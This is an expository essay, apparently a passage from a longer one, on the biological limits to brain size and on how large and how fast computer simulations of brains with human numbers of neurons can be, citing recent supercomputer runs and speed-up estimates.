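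The volume measurements in this comparison are more reliable than the connection measurements, because diffusion MRI misses some fibres and falsely detects others. Several of the smaller species are also represented by only one brain. Other mammals may differ from primates. Puxeddu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of their collection of scans, which found that overall connectivity stays constant across mammals, but they found that modules become denser and more compact in larger brains, which fits a shift towards local wiring.

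The same shift appears among people. In *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014) scanned 138 adults and compared the half with larger brains to the half with smaller brains. The larger brains had more connections within each hemisphere but only marginally more between the hemispheres. The team was testing a 1990s proposal by James Ringo and others that longer delays make the hemispheres of a large brain work more independently.

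Geometry makes fibres longer in any large brain, but the number of neurons that fit into a given volume varies greatly between groups of animals. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* disputes that one scaling law covers all mammals. According to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, the volume of the cortex grows as the number of its neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents but only 0.97 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore need about 45 times the volume in a rodent and 9 times in a primate. This is because neurons are larger in larger rodent brains, while most primate neurons stay small. According to Scientific American, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms if it followed the rodent rule.

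### Food, blood and heat

Large brains use less energy per gram than small ones. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that the total energy use of mammalian brains grows as volume to the power 0.86. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* gives a slightly lower exponent, at which a brain with 100 times the volume needs about 50 times the energy. A body with 100 times the volume needs only 31 times the energy. But brain size rises more slowly than body size across species, so by Karbowski's figures larger animals generally spend a smaller share of their energy on the brain.

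Larger brains contain fewer neurons per cubic centimetre, and Karbowski also estimated that each neuron uses more energy, in proportion to brain volume to the power 0.05 to 0.17. The energy used per synapse falls, in proportion to brain volume to the power −0.15. He suggests that neurons in larger brains fire less often, or that their spikes trigger transmitter release less often, so the extra synapses are less active on average.

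Herculano-Houzel disagreed with Karbowski about energy use per neuron. Karbowski had inferred the number of neurons from their density, whereas she used direct counts for six rodent and primate species. Glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent between the species and showed no trend with brain size, although the brains differed more than 1,000-fold in their number of neurons. Six species is a small sample, but the disagreement matters little for a modest enlargement. Even with Karbowski's highest exponent, doubling a brain's volume would raise the energy use of each neuron by only about 12 per cent.

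By Herculano-Houzel's figures, a billion neurons need 6 kilocalories a day, and a human brain needs about 516. A brain with twice as many neurons would need just over 1,000, roughly half of what many adults eat in a day. One with ten times as many would need more than 5,000, about twice what a person eats to fuel the whole body.

The energy that neurons need was a severe limit for animals that live on raw food. In Scientific American, Herculano-Houzel says that great apes already forage for up to eight hours a day to support a large body and a brain of 20 to 40 billion neurons. She thinks our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available. It is uncertain when cooking began, but her argument about calories is plausible. Physics requires neurons to use energy, but how much an animal can gather in a day depends on how it lives.

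The brain turns nearly all this energy into heat. In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995), Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick asked whether heat might limit the brain's size. Blood carries the heat away, so they calculated how much room the blood vessels would need. Joining eight copies of a brain would double its width. Each copy would keep its own vessels, but the larger brain would also need a wide artery and vein to reach the middle. In their model, the vessels' share of the volume roughly doubles each time the width doubles, rising from about a fourteenth to four-sevenths after three doublings. By then the brain has about 250 times as much room for neurons as a human brain. Blood pressure would hardly need to rise, because most of the resistance is in the smallest vessels.

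They assumed that the brain produces 50 watts of heat. Hofman's figure is 15 watts, which makes cooling even easier. Heat would eventually limit the size of any brain made of cells, but the human brain is far below that limit.

### Birth and childhood

A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright restricts how wide the pelvis can be, which limits the brain's size at birth. Hofman argues that adult brains could still become larger without a radical change in development before birth, because so much of their growth happens afterwards. The skull grows with the brain, so it wouldn't prevent this.

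Primates with larger brains tend to have single births, grow for longer after birth and reproduce later. Hofman estimates that human lifespan doubled as brain volume more than tripled over the past 2.5 million years. A species that matures later produces fewer generations per century, and parents have to feed and protect each child for longer. A larger brain must improve survival or reproduction enough to make up for these disadvantages. These constraints on mammals help explain why evolution might have stopped enlarging the human brain even if a larger one would have been more intelligent.

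### Hofman's peak at 3,500 cubic centimetres

Hofman argues that a brain like ours would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times its present volume. The argument has four steps:

1. In monkeys and apes, including humans, grey matter grows almost in proportion to brain volume, with an exponent of 0.985. White matter grows faster, with an exponent of 1.241.
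2. Extending these trends to larger brains predicts the size of their neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex) together with its white matter.
3. Subtracting this from the volume of the whole brain leaves the room for everything else, including the cerebellum and brainstem. This remainder grows at first, reaches a maximum of 366 cubic centimetres when the brain is 3,575, and falls to zero at about 8,750.
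4. Hofman infers that beyond 3,575 the brain becomes less able to integrate information, although it has more cortical neurons.

A simplified version of the sum shows why there is a peak. Hofman puts cortical grey matter at about 50 per cent of the human brain and white matter at 35 per cent. If x is a brain's volume as a multiple of the human one, the remainder is

x − 0.5x^0.985 − 0.35x^1.241.

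The last term grows fastest, so it must eventually use up all the room. In this version, the remainder is largest at about x = 2, which is reasonably close to Hofman's result.

Changing the exponent moves the peak a long way. Ardesch and colleagues' figure of 1.10, which relates white matter to grey matter, corresponds to about 1.08 in this formula. That moves the peak from 2 to about 65 times the volume of a human brain. Neither trend can be trusted so far beyond the brains it was based on, so this doesn't show that such a brain would work. But a limit that depends so heavily on a disputed exponent is weak evidence that humans are near the maximum.

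Step 4 is even weaker. Hofman describes processing capacity as the ability to integrate large amounts of information in as little time as possible, but he doesn't measure it in any brain. His model instead predicts a peak in the volume of the parts outside the neocortex. He assumes that a brain can't become more capable unless these parts grow, and that evolution would let the neocortex crowd them out. But he also reports that the cerebellum has stayed at 10 to 15 per cent of brain mass in different groups of mammals. His model already departs from that pattern at the predicted peak, where all the parts outside the neocortex together make up only about 10 per cent of the brain.

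He also cites a 1984 calculation by John Prothero and John Sundsten that the total area of the openings through which fibres enter and leave the cortex's folds would be greatest in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. These openings get narrower as the cortex folds more tightly. The result is not far from Hofman's figure, but it concerns a different quantity, so it doesn't confirm that capacity peaks there.

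### The earlier model of Cochrane and colleagues

In Cochrane and colleagues' model, an intelligent system compares its present situation with memories of past ones. They measure its intelligence by how many memories it can consult per second, and this is the quantity they maximise. They do not consider how cleverly it uses the results. They treat each synapse as a memory and assume the brain must be able to compare an incoming signal with all of them.

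If there are M memory elements and each has I partners, a signal can reach all of them in about

P = log M / log I

steps. More partners mean fewer steps, but the extra wiring makes the brain larger, and signals take longer to cross it. With 10¹⁵ elements, 2 milliseconds per synapse and axons that carry spikes at 10 metres a second, they compared three designs:

| Partners per element | Steps | Time at synapses | Width of brain | Time to cross |
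|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 1 ms |
| 10,000 | 4 | about 10 ms | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| All the others | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 10 s |

The middle row resembles a human brain, and its two delays are about equal. Cochrane and colleagues took this as a sign that evolution had produced a near-optimal compromise.

A larger brain could use its extra room for faster axons. Doubling the speed of the axons takes four times the volume, which makes the brain about 1.6 times as wide. Signals then travel twice as fast over 1.6 times the distance, so they arrive only about 1.26 times as quickly. The additional blood vessels cancel part of that gain. Among the designs compared, the best brain had about twice the human volume, and the human brain's performance was 20 to 30 per cent below that optimum.

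Several of Cochrane and colleagues' inputs look wrong. Typical long fibres in the human cortex carry spikes at about 3 metres a second, so a signal would take 33 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres, and the two delays would no longer match. They also put white matter at about 90 per cent of the brain's volume, nearly twice the share that Ardesch and colleagues measured in the cerebrum, and they repeat the myth that people use less than a tenth of their mental capacity. They anticipate doubts about their numbers by noting that performance changes little over a wide range of designs. Small errors would therefore have little effect on their optimum, but a brain somewhat beyond that optimum would also lose very little performance.

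The model's definition of intelligence is a deeper problem, because no brain consults every memory before it acts. Lennie estimates that the cortex has only enough energy for a small fraction of its neurons to signal strongly at once. The definition also rewards quick reactions. A brain that held four times as many useful memories but took five times as long to consult them would score worse, and it would be at a disadvantage if a predator attacked. But it might do better at designing a bridge, where an extra second makes no difference. The model may explain why animals that need to react quickly don't benefit from enormous brains, but it doesn't set a limit on how well a larger brain could think.

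### What whales and elephants show

Some animals have brains larger than Hofman's peak. An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kilograms and a sperm whale's about 8. So mammals can grow, feed and cool brains several times the size of ours, at least in a very large body. The parts outside the neocortex also need not shrink in a very large brain, since 97 per cent of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, according to Scientific American.

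This counts against a general limit on brain size of 3,500 cubic centimetres. Hofman's claim is narrower, since it covers only primate brains that keep their present design, and no living primate has a brain large enough to test it. Elephants and whales don't test it well either, because their cortical neurons are large and widely spaced, so a heavier brain need not have more of them. They don't outthink people, but that doesn't show that a human-type brain of the same size would fail to.

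### What a computer changes

A digital brain would escape the limits of birth, diet and body size. It would still use energy and produce heat, but its owner could buy more electricity and cooling. It could also avoid the noise that stops axons from getting thinner. Transistors have a similar problem, because a single stray atom can affect how a very small one behaves. But according to Scientific American, engineers can respond with a new design, while evolution can only modify existing cells.

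A digital brain would need no white matter, because a computer can store each synapse as an entry in a table and send the spikes of many neurons along a shared cable. But if every neuron were connected to every other, memory and message traffic would still grow with the square of the number of neurons. At one byte per connection, 100 trillion synapses take up 100 terabytes, while connecting all 86 billion neurons to one another would take 7.4 billion terabytes. A digital brain would therefore also have to connect each neuron to only a small fraction of the others.

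The designer of a digital brain would have more freedom to choose how sparsely its neurons connect than evolution allowed. If the number of neurons in a digital human brain doubled and each neuron kept the same number of partners, the synapses would also double, to 200 trillion, but each neuron would connect to only half the former proportion of the brain. Keeping the proportion the same would take 400 trillion synapses. A digital brain with as many neurons as a human one could also have more long-distance connections than fit in a skull, though that might not improve it. Modules let groups of neurons specialise and keep a fault in one place from disrupting the rest, so they may be useful even where wiring takes few resources.

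Signal delay would also limit a digital brain, especially one that is both large and fast. A signal in an optical fibre crosses a 100-metre hall in about half a microsecond. For a brain running in real time, this is 100,000 times shorter than the 50 milliseconds a signal takes to cross a human brain over typical nerve fibres. But if the digital brain ran 100,000 times faster, half a microsecond would be 50 milliseconds of brain time, the same delay as in a human brain. This calculation ignores the time computers need to process and route each message, so the real limit would be reached sooner. A brain that exceeded this limit would have to tolerate longer internal delays than a person's, or consist of modules that can work for longer without exchanging signals.

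## How many neurons a computer can simulate

A digital brain doesn't have to fit in a skull, but a computer has to store its neurons and synapses in memory and deliver every spike to the right place. Two teams have now run models with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Both used point neurons and set the fine wiring at random. These runs are good evidence that a computer can hold a model of that size, but they give little reason to think the model would be a mind.

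### Dividing a brain among processors

No single processor can hold a model of this size. Programmers spread the neurons over thousands of processors and advance the whole model in small steps of brain time. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, used steps of 1 millisecond. At every step, each processor goes through the same cycle:

1. It updates the voltage of each of its own neurons.
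2. It lists the neurons whose voltage has passed the threshold. These have spiked, and it resets their voltage.
3. It sends the list to the other processors that hold receiving neurons.
4. It takes the spikes that have arrived, looks up the synapses they affect, and adds each synapse's strength to the input of the receiving neuron.

The arithmetic in the first step is simple. For a leaky point neuron, the new voltage is

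V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt / C) × [I − g(V(t) − E)],

where I is the input current, E the resting voltage, g the leak, C the membrane's capacity to store charge, and Δt the length of the step.

Sending the spikes is harder. A neuron with 1,000 synapses may have targets on 50 processors, and sending a separate message for every synapse would overload the links between processors. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each processor a stand-in for every neuron elsewhere that has synapses there. When the real neuron spikes, its processor sends one short number to each of the 50 processors. Each recipient finds the stand-in with that number and delivers the spike to the target neurons it holds, so 50 messages replace 1,000.

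Lu and colleagues ran their model on GPUs, graphics chips that perform many calculations at once. While a GPU waits for spikes from other GPUs, it processes those from its own neurons. But at each step, all the GPUs have to wait for the slowest one. The team therefore put neurons that exchange many spikes on the same GPU and tried to give every GPU a similar amount of traffic.

### Memory and messages

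*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed manuscript from September, reports the largest run so far. The simulation used 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each node is a separate computer with its own processors and memory, and can perform at most about 120.6 trillion calculations a second, which gives a combined maximum of about 2.2 quintillion. The simulation sustained 24.44 quadrillion calculations a second, or 1.1 per cent of that maximum.

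Most of the arithmetic capacity went unused because delivering a spike mostly involves fetching data from memory. The processor reads a synapse's entry and then does little more than an addition. The receiving neurons' data is also scattered through memory, so the processor can't read it efficiently in one block.

Messages between nodes also waste capacity because they are short. The average message in CerebroSim is 357 bytes long, but the network reaches its full rate only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent separately, these messages would use only about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity. Each node also sends many messages, because it runs 16 copies of the program and each copy sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average.

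Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are going the same way. They also take advantage of conduction delays, which slow a living brain but make a simulated one easier to run. In their model a spike takes 76 steps on average to reach its target, so the computer can transmit it at any point before then. The program sends urgent spikes first and the rest when traffic is light. In tests, these methods improved overall performance by 59 to 262 per cent over standard communication routines.

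Realistic wiring slows simulations further. In a smaller test, Lu and colleagues compared wiring based on brain scans with an artificial layout in which each block of tissue connected to only two neighbours. The artificial version ran much faster, though it had the same number of neurons and synapses. A record neuron count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the neurons are connected.

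Newer computers won't automatically solve this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing power has tripled, while the speed at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they can exchange data 1.4-fold. At those rates, processing power grows 59,000-fold in twenty years, memory access 110-fold and communication 29-fold. Memory capacity has also fallen behind. El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer, has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

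Arithmetic matters more when the neurons are detailed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a leaky point neuron takes 4 to 40 calculations per millisecond of brain time. Modeling the neuron's ion channels explicitly raises this to between a few hundred and well over a thousand. Dividing the neuron into compartments, so that its branches can have different voltages, multiplies the number of calculations again.

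### The largest runs

Simulations came close to the human neuron count some time ago. Lu and colleagues list a run of IBM's Compass simulator with 65 billion neurons, though it had only 16 trillion synapses. More recent projects differ mainly in how many synapses they include and how much detail they give each neuron. In November 2025, the Allen Institute's press release *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* announced a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Golosio and colleagues are preparing software for JUPITER, the new supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany.

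| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion, point | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs in 3,503 nodes |
| Mouse cortex (Allen Institute and partners) | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes |
| Random network (Golosio and colleagues) | 230 million, point | 2.6 trillion | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs |
| The same, projected | 20 billion, point | 100 trillion | JUPITER, not yet run |
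| Human brain (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion, point | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes |

Memory limited the size of Lu and colleagues' simulation. Their GPUs had 224 terabytes in total, or 4.7 bytes per synapse even if the neurons used no memory. That is very little space to record a synapse's source, type and strength. Golosio and colleagues say that the software Lu's group used does not store information about individual synapses.

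The mouse model is far smaller but much more detailed. It divides each neuron's branching shape into many compartments and tracks the voltage and flow of ions in each. The website of its simulator, Neulite, describes the neurons as "perisomatic", meaning they have active ion channels around the cell body and simpler, passive branches. So even these neurons leave out part of what real branches do. Fugaku held about 62 of them per node, against 4.7 million point neurons per node in CerebroSim. LineShine's nodes are more powerful than Fugaku's, and a team can fit more neurons on each node if it accepts a slower run, but most of the 75,000-fold gap comes from the extra computing resources that detailed neurons need.

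The JUPITER figure is a projection. Golosio and colleagues ran their test network on up to 1,024 GPUs. To estimate larger sizes, they used four GPUs, each of which built its share of a bigger network as if the rest of the network existed, without exchanging any spikes. This is a reasonable test of whether the network would fit in memory, but not of how well it would run. The test network is also very simple, with two kinds of neurons connected at random. When the same team simulated 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex with realistic connections, the model had 4.13 million neurons and represented each area by a patch of one square millimetre.

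### A closer look at CerebroSim

CerebroSim is the only one of these runs to combine a human number of neurons with a commonly quoted human number of synapses. It also scales well. In a weak-scaling test, engineers enlarge the network and the machine together, so that each node always has the same amount of work and the running time ideally stays constant. Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes 128-fold, from 144 to 18,432, and measured an efficiency of 91 per cent, meaning the largest run took about 10 per cent longer than the smallest. With setup and shutdown time included, the efficiency was 77 per cent, and the largest run took 30 per cent longer. Either figure suggests that a bigger machine could run a bigger network without communication bringing it to a halt, at least for a moderate increase.

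The network resembles a particular brain much less than its size suggests. Feng and colleagues started from MRI scans, which divide the brain into small blocks called voxels, and gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They divided the cortex's 16 billion neurons among 18,432 voxels, an average of roughly 870,000 each.

Diffusion MRI estimates how strongly the voxels connect. The program turns each estimate into a probability by dividing it by the total for the voxel that sends the connections. If a voxel's estimates for three others were 6, 3 and 1, a new connection from it would have a 60 per cent chance of going to the first, 30 per cent to the second and 10 per cent to the third. The program then randomly picks which neurons to connect, following general rules about the layers and cell types of the cortex, and draws the strengths and delays of the connections from bell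 curves.

The wiring therefore resembles a human brain's at the level of voxels, but the connections between individual neurons are randomly sampled. Another sample from the same scans would give a different network, and neither would match the scanned person's brain neuron by neuron. If a person's memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, the model contains none of that person's memories.

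It can't form new ones either, because its synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity, saying that biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain.

The team shows little of the model's activity. They plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels in the area that handles touch. The firing is steadier under "normal" settings and more clustered under "epilepsy" settings. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners record. They do not report the model perceiving, deciding or doing anything.

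### Synapses that need no storage

A computer can recreate static, random synapses whenever it needs them instead of storing them. A pseudo-random number generator turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. When a neuron spikes, CerebroSim can work out the right seed, generate that neuron's synapses with their targets, strengths and delays, deliver the spike, and discard the synapses. The next time the neuron spikes, the same seed gives the same synapses. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny had earlier used this approach on GPUs.

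Feng and colleagues calculate that, with ordinary storage, the memory processor i needs grows in proportion to αᵢN + Eᵢ, where N is the number of neurons in the whole model, αᵢ is the proportion of them with at least one synapse on that processor, and Eᵢ is the number of synapses the processor handles. With regeneration, it grows in proportion to αᵢN alone. In a test on 144 nodes with 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions, the method cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the usual amount. Feng and colleagues don't say whether the full run used the method.

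Regenerating synapses from a seed would not work for an emulation of a particular person. The seed gives a synapse's starting strength, but not the changes that came from learning a language or recognising a friend. A computer could store only the synapses that had changed and regenerate the others, but the number stored would grow as the brain learned. An adult's brain has had decades of experience, so its emulation would probably have to store nearly all its synapses.

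An engineer could likewise enlarge a simulated brain by adding a trillion randomly wired synapses, using almost no extra memory. But the synapses would start to take up memory as soon as learning changed them.

### Memory for a larger brain

How much memory would a full set of stored synapses need? Suppose each one takes 12 bytes: 4 for the receiving neuron, 4 for the strength, and 4 for the delay and type. Then 100 trillion synapses need

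10¹⁴ × 12 bytes = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or 1.2 petabytes. A LineShine node has 576 gigabytes of memory, so the 18,432 nodes in the CerebroSim run had 10.6 petabytes and the whole machine, with 22,680 nodes, has 13.1. The synapses would fit easily.

A real program needs extra room for neurons, indexes and messages on their way. CerebroSim's whole-brain model runs on no fewer than 4,608 nodes, which have 2.65 petabytes, or about 27 bytes per synapse. This gives a more cautious estimate:

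| Size of brain | Synapses | Memory at 12 bytes each | Memory at 27 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 trillion | 1.2 petabytes (9% of LineShine) | 2.7 petabytes (21%) |
| Ten times larger | 1,000 trillion | 12 petabytes (92%) | 27 petabytes (2 LineShines) |
| A hundred times larger | 10,000 trillion | 120 petabytes (9 LineShines) | 270 petabytes (21 LineShines) |

If memory were the only limit, one or two machines of a kind that already exists could hold a point-neuron brain ten times the size of ours, and a group of ten or twenty could hold one a hundred times the size. Such a group would be enormously expensive but physically possible.

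The table assumes that each neuron keeps the same number of synapses however large the brain becomes. If each neuron instead stayed connected to the same proportion of the brain, the bottom row would apply to a brain only ten times larger. If a human brain has 500 trillion synapses, as Bostrom once assumed, every figure is five times too low. Simulating learning would raise the figures further, because the computer may need to store each synapse's recent activity as well as its strength.

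The most important uncertainty is how much detail a simulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations a second for a human brain, depending on how much biology the model includes. Computers passed the lowest estimate years ago, but if the highest is right, no foreseeable computer could run even one human brain, let alone a larger one.

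### Brain-sized networks and brains

Markus Diesmann of Jülich, who worked on the JUPITER software, argues that large networks behave differently from small ones, so neuroscientists need full-sized simulations. A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose each neuron receives 10,000 inputs from neurons picked at random. In a network of 10 million neurons, two neurons have on average

10,000² / 10,000,000 = 10

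inputs in common, or 0.1 per cent of the total. In a network of 100,000 they share 1,000, or 10 per cent, and will tend to fire together much more.

A modeller could restore the original 0.1 per cent by giving each neuron in the small network only 100 inputs. But each input would then have to be 100 times stronger to have the same total effect, and if the inputs are independent, the total would fluctuate ten times as much, relative to its average, as it would with 10,000 inputs. A scaled-down network therefore can't reproduce everything about a large one, which is a good reason to build big simulations. But this reason concerns patterns of firing and doesn't show that a larger network would be more intelligent.

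Nowotny, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, replies that building a simulation the size of a brain is not the same as simulating the brain. Both men can be right, because full size may be necessary to reproduce a human brain's activity but is certainly not sufficient. CerebroSim has the right number of neurons but no accurate connectome, so it is not even a minimal brain emulation.

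Nobody could supply that connectome today. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. It contains around 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, checking the local axon of a single neuron of a common type in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. New software may cut this time greatly, since one system reportedly makes checking 84 times faster. Storage is a smaller problem. Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025, but compression could shrink them more than 100-fold.

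A complete wiring diagram would still leave the strengths of the synapses uncertain. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry. Shape helps, because in mouse cortex a synapse's size predicts its strength. Recording what every neuron does and adjusting the model to match would also help, but no one has recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons, just over 1 per cent of the brain's neurons, and are generally too slow to pick out single spikes.

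Lu and colleagues tried to get around this with brain scans. A scanner gives only one signal for a voxel with hundreds of thousands of neurons, which is too little data to set each of their model's more than 10 trillion adjustable values separately. They therefore assumed that the values for neurons of the same type in the same place come from a shared distribution. They adjusted these distributions in a smaller model, with 200 million neurons, until its simulated scanner signal followed a real person's, then used the results to draw values for the full model. In a visual task, the correlation between the full model's signal and the person's was above 0.65. That is a respectable fit, but a huge number of different brains would fit equally well, and this method can't be used to identify which one is the person's.

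Most large models also leave out much of the brain's chemistry. Besides the transmitters that act at a single synapse, neurons release substances that spread further and change how whole groups of cells respond. There are hundreds of these signals, and biologists have sensors for only a few. Models usually leave out non-neuronal cells too. Some of this may not matter for thinking, but nobody yet knows which parts a model can omit.

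More computing power can't fill these gaps. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that even with vastly more of it, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. It estimated that emulating a human brain is a few decades away, and that emulating the brain of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish is three to eight years away. The fly has only about 140,000 neurons, but its connectome is known. Models built on that connectome have correctly predicted how particular neurons respond and what certain circuits do in feeding and grooming. No one has shown as much with a simulation of 86 billion randomly connected neurons.

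## How fast a simulated brain could run

The largest brain simulations run far slower than a living brain. Lu and colleagues' model with 86 billion neurons took at least 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. People who reason from the speed of transistors nevertheless expect digital brains to run ten thousand or a million times faster than ours. Their estimates depend on a guess about how many steps a computer must take in sequence to do the work of one neuron. Existing simulations take far more steps than the guessed number, and large ones also lose time sending signals between processors.

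### The argument from component speed

Bostrom's figures of 200 spikes a second for a neuron and 2 billion cycles a second for a processor differ by a factor of ten million. They would imply that a digital brain could run ten million times faster only if a processor could do a neuron's work for one spike in a single cycle. Bostrom doesn't claim that speedup in the passage that AI Impacts reprints.

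Suppose a neural event lasts T seconds, an electronic step takes t seconds, and the computer needs n steps in sequence to reproduce the event. Then

speed-up = T / (n × t).

Only steps in sequence count towards n, because a computer with enough processors can do the rest of the work at the same time.

The economist Robin Hanson chose a much larger speedup in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of brain emulations. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits he knew of could switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in the time such a circuit takes to switch 10,000 times, an emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thought this feasible, provided that energy and cooling were cheap enough. He also expected the cost of running an emulation to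 rise nearly in proportion to its speed over a wide range, because a brain's work divides well among processors.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a lower estimate. It puts the fastest neurons at about a hundred spikes a second and transistors at billions of switches a second. If simulating one spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

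| | Neural event (T) | Electronic step (t) | Steps in sequence (n) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's ratio, read as a speed-up | 5 ms | 0.5 ns | 1 | 10 million |
| Hanson | 20 ms | 0.0015 ns | 10,000 | about 1 million |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10 ms | 1 ns | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The supplement's figure illustrates what existing transistors would permit, and is not a prediction of how many operations a full simulation needs. The thousand operations cover passing on the information in a spike, but not deciding whether to spike. The supplement gives no agreed figure for that decision, but says it would be surprising if it needed well over a thousand more steps in sequence. It also assumes that engineers would build as much of the brain as possible into fixed circuits. In the simplest version, each neuron is either firing or silent, and wiring alone determines which neurons fire next.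 Such a device would run at the speed of its transistors, but the supplement acknowledges that it would probably be too crude to do a brain's work and that it couldn't learn.

None of these values of n comes from a working simulation. The speed-up also depends heavily on t. Hanson used the switching time of a record-breaking circuit, but a processor's clock cycle is much longer because a signal has to pass through many transistors each cycle. At 2 billion cycles a second, his 10,000 steps would take 5 microseconds, and the speed-up would fall from a million to 4,000.

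### Counting the steps in a real simulation

A model by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann has become the standard test of simulation speed. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 point neurons and about 300 million synapses, and uses wiring data from rats and cats. The record is 22.7 times faster than real time, which Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues reported in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). They used four chips that the British company Graphcore designed for machine learning. Each chip has 1,472 small processors, or cores, and each core has its own memory beside it, so data reaches it quickly.

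The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At a speed-up of 22.7, each step takes

0.1 ms / 22.7 ≈ 4.4 microseconds,

which is about 8,150 cycles of the chip's clock. A neural event of 10 milliseconds spans a hundred steps, or 815,000 cycles in sequence, where the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book assumes 1,000 operations. Hanson's 20-millisecond event would take 1.6 million cycles instead of 10,000.

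Delivering spikes takes up the largest part of this time, and updating the neurons takes up the smallest. About 25 neurons spike in an average step, and their spikes reach about 96,000 synapses. The chips divide this work among 35,328 threads, the separate streams of instructions that the cores run, so each thread handles an average of only 2.7 synapses. But the connections are random, and Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest thread gets about 18. The other threads must wait for it before starting the next step.

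The measurement shows that most of the time is spent getting each spike to the right place, a step largely omitted from the estimates based on component speed. A neuron's work may not need 815,000 cycles, because these are general-purpose chips, and circuits designed for one particular brain could skip most of the lookups.

It also shows that more hardware can make a simulation slower. When the team spread the same network over eight chips, the maximum speed-up fell to 15.6, and each step took 6.4 microseconds. Each core had half as much work to do, but the extra communication took more time than this saved. In a brain simulation, the part of the task that can't run in parallel grows as the machine gets larger. Amdahl's law assumes that this part stays the same size, so it would predict a small gain here.

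Speeds have improved a lot in eight years. In 2018 this model ran at 0.4 times real time on a cluster of ordinary processors. By 2023 a single graphics card had reached 3.7 times real time, and neuroAIx, a system of 35 reprogrammable chips, had reached 20. The new record is only 11 per cent faster than neuroAIx. Neuroscientists would like a speed-up of 100, mainly to study learning, which happens over hours or days of brain time. At the record speed of 22.7 times real time, simulating a day of brain time takes about an hour.

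### Larger models run more slowly

The Graphcore record was set on four chips. A human brain has a hundred trillion synapses, 330,000 times as many as the test model, so simulating it at the same number of synapses per chip would take 1.3 million chips. Spikes would also have to travel across enough equipment to fill several buildings, whereas the four chips sit in one box. Schöfmann and colleagues expect that even the next-largest standard models, which have at least ten times as many neurons as the test model, will be hard to fit into the memory of this kind of chip.

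The human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues slowed as its neurons became more active. One second of brain time took 65 seconds at an average of 7 spikes a second per neuron, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. Real cortical neurons fire much less often than that, so a realistic model might run faster. But extending the trend to zero spikes gives roughly 50 seconds, which suggests that at low rates the computer spends most of its time on work it must do whether or not neurons spike.

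| Model | Neurons | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex, four chips (Schöfmann and colleagues) | 77,169 | 22.7 |
| The same, eight chips | 77,169 | 15.6 at most |
| Marmoset cortex, 174 nodes | 9.7 million | 0.12 |
| Cat-sized cerebellum, 2019 | 1 billion | 1.3 |
| IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 0.003 |
| Human brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 0.008 to 0.015 |

The marmoset model illustrates how communication limits speed. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, simulated 1.5 seconds of activity in 116 areas of the monkey's cortex. Their new software took 18 seconds on 58 nodes and 13 seconds on 174, so tripling the nodes cut the time by just over a quarter. NEST, a widely used simulator, slowed from 72 seconds on 58 nodes to 295 seconds on 174.

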